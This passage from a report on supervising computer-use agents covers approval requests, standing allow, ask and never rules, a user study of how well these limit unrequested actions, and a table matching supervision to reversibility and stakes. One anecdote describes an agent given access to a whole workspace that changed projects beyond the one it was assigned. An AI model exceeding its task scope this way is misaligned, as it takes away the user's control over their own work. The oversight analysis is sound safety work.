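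The two sides largely agree that only some actions need a person's approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* doesn't call for approval of every action, and few supporters of access limits would let an agent empty a bank account without asking. They disagree mainly about how many actions are important enough to need approval, and whether people will read the requests they get.

Yan tested a version of this dispute. Some participants approved all 18 actions one by one. Others first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group with standing rules blocked less of the unrequested activity, by about 20 percentage points. They answered about 11 requests instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

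The experiment shows that people are reluctant to set firm limits, but it is only weak evidence against the limits themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they applied to. However, such rules can also block actions the user wants. For example, a ban on spending money would stop the agent from booking a taxi the user had asked for.

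For a third group, a model decided which actions needed approval. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but they still approved 46% of them.

Access limits that are too wide don't stop an agent from making changes nobody requested. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

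The best arrangement is probably to block whatever the task never needs and have the agent ask only before the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic used a model to estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 59 actions per session would make about one request every two sessions, which is rare enough that people might read it. The rate would be higher for office work that involves a lot of email, but still far below one request per action.

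### Matching supervision to the task

How closely people should supervise an agent on a task depends on whether they can undo its actions, how easily they can check the result, and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Task | Can someone undo it? | Is it easy to check? | Stakes | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming 2,000 photographs in a copied folder | Yes | Yes | Low | Look through the result |
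| Making an expense report from 200 receipts | Yes, if the agent can't change the receipts | Mostly | Moderate | Check the finished workbook |
| Choosing a city for a new shop from market data | Yes, until someone signs a lease | No | High | Approve the plan, then review it partway and at the end |
| Paying 40 supplier invoices | Often not | Yes | High | Approve each payment |

When an agent renames copies of 2,000 photographs, the user doesn't need to approve each name. The user can scroll through the folder afterwards and, if the names are wrong, delete the copies and start again.

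For the expense report, the consultant can let the agent work alone and compare the total with her bank statement at the end. She should spend most of her time on the receipts that match no payment, because she may be the only one who knows what happened. But the agent still needs her approval before emailing a hotel for a missing invoice, even though the rest of the job needs none.

The choice of city needs more attention, although the agent only reads data and writes a report. The agent's answer may depend on whether it measures demand by population, income or spending. Someone who knows the business should approve the measures before the agent starts, then check the data once the agent has prepared it, because a mistake there would affect everything that follows. Approving each command would add almost nothing, since none of the commands can do much damage or reveal a poor choice of measure.

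Each payment on the supplier invoices is easy to check but may be impossible to recover. The agent can prepare a list with the supplier, amount and account number for each payment, and a person can make the payments through the bank, which the agent can't access. At 33 seconds each, 40 payments take 22 minutes. The agent could also mark any account number that differs from the one the company last used for that supplier. If three of the 40 account numbers have changed, the person can phone those three suppliers before paying them.
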